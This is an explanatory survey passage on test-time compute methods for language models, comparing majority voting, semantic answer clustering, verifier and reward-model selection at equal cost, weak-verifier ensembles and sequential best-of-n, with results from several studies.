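Counting votes requires final answers that a program can compare. Two essays may give the same advice in different words, so exact matching would count them as votes for different answers. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) group answers by meaning instead. They convert each answer to an embedding and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. For each prompt, they stop merging at the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next. They then take the largest group and return the answer most similar to the others in it.

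They tested this on 120 open-ended prompts, 80 questions with longer factual answers and 50 MATH problems, using up to 64 samples from each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On MATH, where the method compared extracted final answers, the best result for each model was 10 to 29 points above a single sample. A larger test of one of the models on 200 problems showed a gain of 8.5 points with 32 samples. On open-ended prompts, the best gain was only 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. There was no clear gain on the factual questions.

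The main reason was that the answers varied little. With eight samples per open-ended prompt from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the largest group typically contained 97% of the answers. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" began the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. Returning the most typical answer in the whole pool, without grouping, worked equally well. This is the similarity rule of Jinnai and colleagues without the proxy score.

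Without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the same model gave much more varied answers, and the largest group typically contained 38% of them. However, the answers were also much worse, and voting did not make up for that. Similarly, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points.

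Some of the apparent agreement may come from the method. Ahmed and Elafifi note that answers with the same structure but different content can end up in one group, so two answers that disagree on an important fact could count as votes for the same view. When the groups represent different opinions, returning the largest one hides the minority view, which is a serious drawback on questions where reasonable people disagree.

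Other methods define agreement differently. Universal self-consistency, a 2023 method by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, shows the base model all of its answers and asks which is most consistent with the others. In tests by Ahmed and Elafifi, it gained 0.33 points on open-ended prompts with eight samples but showed no measurable benefit with 64. On MATH, it scored 12 points lower with 16 samples than a single answer did. ModeX, from 2026, groups answers by shared word sequences, so it can separate paraphrases that embeddings would group together. A reward model does not need matching answers, and it can still rank 64 essays that make the same argument.

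## Reward-model selection and voting compared at equal cost

Studies often compare reward-model selection with voting at the same number of candidates. This favors the reward model, because voting needs no second model and the saved compute could generate more candidates.

### What an equal-cost comparison holds fixed

The cost of a method has to include every call to the verifier. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for a verifier that writes out its reasoning and is the same size as the base model. If a system samples S solutions and checks each one V times, its total cost, counted in solutions, is

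S · (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. With λ = 1, a vote over 64 answers costs as much as 32 answers that the verifier checks once each. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per solution, a single checked solution costs as much as a vote over 65.

Whether checking 32 answers with a verifier beats voting over 64 depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and its other answers are all rare. A plain vote is then right about 75% of the time with 32 answers and 83% with 64, by a normal approximation. Now suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, and the system checks 32 answers and votes among those that pass. If the verifier accepts half of the candidates with the common wrong answer, accuracy rises to about 96%. If it accepts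 90% of them, accuracy is about 74%, so voting over 64 answers is the better use of compute. The two methods are equally accurate when the verifier accepts about 77% of them.

For a fair comparison, every rule should also choose from the same candidates, so that a lucky sample doesn't favor one rule, and the same program should extract and match the final answers. Best-of-n accuracy can peak at a small n, while voting accuracy often levels off, so a large fixed n can put best-of-n at a disadvantage. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best n on a separate set of problems. Choosing it on the test problems would favor whichever method has more settings to tune.

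A strong verifier can also beat a vote by solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) therefore separates solving from selecting in its comparison of five verifiers on one fixed pool of answers to questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidate answers. If a verifier could have answered correctly without them, its lead over the vote is a reason to use that model directly, but little evidence that it selects well.

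### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Singhi and colleagues used the same language model to solve problems and to check solutions. For the main experiment, GPT-4o was given the reference solutions and wrote example checks, and Singhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the checks that reached the right verdict. They generated up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems and up to 32 checks of each solution. Best-of-n returned the solution with the highest average probability of a "yes" verdict.

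With 32 checks per solution, best-of-n matched the accuracy of voting using a quarter as many solutions. But with the checks included, it needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. The table shows this and other results from the same study. "Trained" means the verifier had special training, and the multiples compare the compute used by best-of-n with that used by voting.

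| Model | Test | Compute to match voting | Reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA-Diamond | Not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

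Voting works better when compute is limited, because checking a solution uses compute that could have generated at least one more. In the main experiment, though, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and beyond that point only the verifier benefited from more compute. The gains were largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. For Llama-3.1-8B, a trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

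Some of these gains are too small to mean much. A gain of 2.5 percentage points on the 64-question GPQA test would be fewer than two questions. The study used the verifier only for best-of-n, and a weighted vote with the same checks might have overtaken the plain vote with less compute.

The study also estimates how to divide a compute budget large enough for checks between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of total compute, and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39 power. With ten times the compute, a system should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

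### Reward models that only read the answer

Reading a finished answer is much faster than writing out a check of it. But for models of the same size, reading a token takes about as many arithmetic operations as writing one, so a large reward model can use more compute than a small base model.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and a PRM with 7 billion. The table gives their results on MATH and the average over five tests, which also cover olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles. Compute is measured in trillions of operations per MATH problem and includes scoring.

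| Rule | Compute | MATH | Five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 5 answers | 9.1 | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| Plain vote, 25 answers | 44.6 | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote, 5 answers | 52.0 | 78.0% | 54.5% |
| Weighted vote, 25 answers | 253.1 | 80.5% | 59.4% |

With 25 answers each, the weighted vote beats the plain vote by 4.0 points on MATH and 3.2 points on average, but it uses almost six times as much compute. At roughly equal compute, a weighted vote over five answers scores 1.5 points higher than a plain vote over 25 on MATH, but 1.7 points lower on average. The PRM's training problems came from MATH, which probably explains why its scores were worth the extra compute there and not on the other tests.

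The compute for 25 weighted votes is enough for about 140 plain votes, a number the researchers did not test. On MATH, going from 5 to 25 plain votes added only 1.3 points, so a similar proportional increase, from 25 to 140, would probably not reach 80.5%. On the five-test average, going from 5 to 25 added 3.2 points, and going to 140 might close much of the remaining gap. The PRM was also unusually large for such a small base model. If the two had been the same size, scoring would have roughly doubled the compute instead of multiplying it by almost six.

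Fadeeva and colleagues also designed a method that uses scores while the base model is writing and then takes a plain vote. The base model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

(v · q)^α,

where v is the PRM's estimate that the step is correct, q is another model's estimate that the solution will end correctly, and α sets how strictly to filter. With v = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the chance of acceptance is 72% for α = 1 but less than 4% for α = 10. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, with higher odds for better scores.

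A vote over five solutions written this way averaged 63.1% with α = 10, 3.7 points above the weighted vote over 25 answers, and used about 15% more compute. That was the best of four settings tried on the test problems, but α = 5 still reached 61.9% with about 5% more compute. The method needs extra training for the model that estimates q. Inflated scores harm it less than they harm beam search, because its choices are partly random and the final vote ignores the scores.

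### When correct answers are in the minority

Two methods with similar average accuracy can differ greatly on particular questions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* compared voting over 32 candidates with best-of-32 selection by its own verifier, on questions with at least one correct and one wrong candidate. The table divides the questions by whether most candidates were correct. The approximate figures are derived from the verifier's overall accuracy.

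| Test and pool | Questions | Vote | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, mostly correct | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, other pools | 1,387 | 38.8% | About 93% |
| GSM8K, mostly correct | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, other pools | 141 | 19.3% | About 38% |

Across all GSM8K questions, the verifier beat voting by only 1.1 points, 76.5% to 75.4%. It gained about 27 questions on which correct candidates were in the minority and lost about 23 on which they were in the majority. Han and colleagues' rule of using best-of-n only when fewer than half of the candidates agree could have kept part of the gain and avoided some of the loss. On Countdown, voting still found 38.8% of the correct answers that were in the minority, evidently because the wrong candidates often disagreed with each other.

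The comparison therefore depends strongly on the base model's accuracy. When a model is right on most attempts, the vote is already close to the ceiling set by coverage, and a verifier has little to add. *Selecting or Solving?* likewise found that whether a verifier beat the vote depended first on how close the vote was to that ceiling, and that the verifier's strength mattered only when there was room for improvement. On TempCompass, a video test, a verifier from a different model than the generator gained 7.94 points over self-consistency.

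Harder questions leave more room to improve on voting. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per question from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Coverage exceeded voting accuracy by 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on MATH-500 and 18 on the mathematics questions of JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems. With larger models, the gap on GSM8K was only 2.1 points.

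### How strong the verifier has to be

Agrawal and colleagues also calculate when a verifier's verdict should overrule a vote. In their GSM8K development data, answers with one of four votes were correct 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three 77.8%. Dividing the chance of being right by the chance of being wrong gives odds of 0.11, 1.04 and 3.5. In a 3–1 split, the majority answer's odds are about 32 times those of the lone answer.

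The verifier's approval of the lone answer should overrule this majority only if the verifier is more than 32 times as likely to approve a correct candidate as a wrong one. If the vote splits 2–1–1, the ratio must exceed 9.7 for a lone answer to overrule the leading one, and in a tie any ratio above 1 is useful. A verifier that approves 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 9, so it can break a tie but can't overrule the leading answer in either of the other votes.

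When the base models checked their own answers, the ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had ratios of 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench. The table shows the resulting accuracies. In a structured check, the verifier had to quote the facts and list the conditions that each solution relied on. In a free-form check, it could reason in any format before choosing.

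| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Base model's own structured check | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, structured check | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, free-form check | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one correct answer | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The same structured check lowered accuracy with a weak verifier and raised it with a strong one. It did worse than free-form checking because GPT-OSS-120B often rated no candidate as sound, and the system then kept the majority answer.

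Half of the problems were altered versions of existing ones, and GPT-OSS-120B had helped decide which to include. That could have favored it as the verifier. On the original problems alone, free-form checking still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points.

All the rules chose from the same candidates, but they used different amounts of compute. Free-form checking used 21%, 49% and 69% more tokens, about as many as one to three more answers per question would take. The fourth answer had improved the vote by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so giving the vote a few more answers would probably not have closed the gap. The compute per token was also similar, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, although all of them must be in memory.

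The researchers did not test how many of these problems GPT-OSS-120B solves on its own. If it solves more that way than by choosing among the smaller models' answers, a developer who can run it has little reason to sample from the smaller models.

### Combining weak verifiers

Several weaker verifiers can partly replace a strong one if the system can estimate how reliable each one is. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) collected 33 reward models and prompted judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. With correctness labels for all the data, a weighted combination was up to 11.2 points more accurate than a plain average. With labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of such learned combinations fell by 20.1% on average.

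Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, avoids most of the labeling by estimating each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and the verifiers make independent errors. Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of candidates. Two that are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. With three or more verifiers, each one's accuracy can be calculated from the agreement rates of all the pairs, if the verifiers are better than chance. Weaver also drops the least reliable verifiers and uses a few labeled questions to estimate how many candidates are correct.

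Verifiers that share mistakes also agree more often, and Weaver treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tasks. Across the main tests, it outperformed majority voting by 13.5% and an unweighted average of the verifiers by 17.1%. The unweighted average evidently did worse than majority voting, so adding verifiers without weighting them can waste compute.

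Scoring every answer with dozens of large models takes far more compute than a vote. A single model with 400 million parameters, trained to reproduce Weaver's scores, kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less compute for scoring. Reading a candidate with a model of that size takes about 0.6% of the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write it, so scoring 100 candidates takes less compute than generating one more. With such a small verifier, comparing selection rules at an equal number of candidates is nearly the same as comparing them at equal compute. The full set of verifiers still has to score the training data once, and the small model may be less reliable on new kinds of questions.

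Another option is to combine base models instead of verifiers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a vote among several independently trained models, with one answer from each, and reports that this can outperform PRMs. If one model makes the same mistake in every sample, the other models can outvote it, provided they don't share the mistake. The comparison with ordinary self-consistency uses as many models as samples, so both methods generate the same number of answers, but their compute may differ because an answer from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

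### Reasoning models

The limited evidence on models with long chains of reasoning still favors voting at small compute budgets. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on MATH, AIME and GPQA. In both groups, majority voting outperformed best-of-n and methods that ask a model to revise its answers. Results for the revision methods that used the most compute are less certain because the study ran those methods only once.

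In Singhi and colleagues' tests, voting's advantage may have been smaller with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, than with Llama-3.3-70B. When the models checked their own solutions, both needed four times as much compute as voting to match it. QwQ gained 2.5% at 16 times the compute, while Llama needed 64 times for a 1.7% gain. But QwQ was tested on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems and is much harder than MATH, the benchmark used for Llama, so the difference may come from the problems or from chance.

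Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkBooster*, used a PRM to select among answers from GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 70.3% to 72.2%, a gain of about four of the 198 questions. This shows that selection can still help a larger reasoning model a little, but the test did not include voting.

### When answers have no common form

Plain voting only works when a program can tell which answers match. When it can't, a reward model can usefully be compared with a single answer and with scores that take less compute. Code is a common example, because two correct programs can look completely different. Smirnov and colleagues tested best-of-n on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. Using a PRM to choose among programs from GPT-OSS-120B raised the share that produced correct results from 26% to 30%, and the share with valid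 syntax from 82% to 87%. The share that compiled fell from 65% to 64%, which the researchers attribute to the PRM's tendency to choose more complex programs.

PRMs gave the best results on mathematics, but when Qwen3-8B wrote short programs for HumanEval+, they did not consistently beat scores based on the base model's own token probabilities, which take almost no computation. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that programs were out-of-distribution for their PRM because it had learned mostly from mathematics. A developer who cannot use voting therefore has reason to compare a reward model with the base model's confidence before adopting the reward model.

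### Showing the model its best earlier answers

Best-of-n and voting draw their candidates independently, so a good early answer has no effect on later ones. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, propose a method called reward-filtered sequential best-of-n:

1. Sample an answer and score it.
2. If the score is at least γ, add the answer to the prompt for later samples.
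3. After n samples, return the answer with the highest score.

The theory treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering. Suppose it uses a careful approach 10% of the time and a hasty one 90% of the time. The careful approach produces a high-scoring answer in 30% of attempts and an excellent one in 5%. For the hasty approach, the figures are 1% and 0.1%. An independent sample is then excellent 0.6% of the time. If the prompt already contains one high-scoring answer, the probability of the careful approach rises to 77%, and the chance of an excellent answer rises to 3.9%. With two such answers in the prompt, the chance of an excellent answer is almost 5%.

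The benefit is greatest on hard problems. If best-of-n needs M samples and collecting enough good examples takes m, the new method needs roughly √(m · M), ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming the best approach succeeds often enough. With M = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 1,000 samples. If M is smaller than m, there is no saving. The theorem treats the proxy score as the true reward, so it does not cover the main danger, which is that a wrong answer with a high score enters the prompt and the model repeats the mistake.

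The researchers tested the method with two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model, on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics competitions. It consistently beat ordinary best-of-n. Its lead held or grew with larger budgets on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but best-of-n gradually caught up on GPQA-Diamond, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. On MATH-500, values of the threshold γ from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 let in too few answers to be useful.

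With AceMath-7B-RM, an outcome reward model, accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, and the researchers suspect overoptimization. They did not compare the method with voting. A vote over these answers would be harder to interpret, since later answers may agree with earlier ones only because the model has seen them. The method also requires longer prompts, and the system cannot generate all the answers in parallel.

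### Use in working systems

Developers often care more about price than about operations, and they can spend the same money on a better base model or on extra samples. Brown and colleagues compared these options in 2024 on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues at a total cost of $10.80. A single attempt per issue solved 24.00% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.70% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. The models and prices are long out of date. The comparison also counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the tests, so it applies only where a system has a reliable checker.

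ThinkBooster, the software that Smirnov and colleagues built for their experiments, adds selection to an existing application by running between it and the language model. It generates and scores the extra answers, then returns one result. The developer chooses the selection method in the service's web address. Some methods need token probabilities or the model's internal state, which many commercial services do not provide. Majority voting and best-of-n with a prompted judge need only the text of the answers, so they also work with closed models.

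Phones and other small devices have little room for a second model, so *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) uses the base model as its own verifier. After each solution, the system adds a short question about whether the solution is correct, and a small extra layer converts the model's final embedding into a score between 0 and 1. The system then uses these scores to weight a vote. Scoring adds little compute per candidate, and a developer can check whether it is worthwhile by comparing the weighted vote with a plain vote over the same answers.
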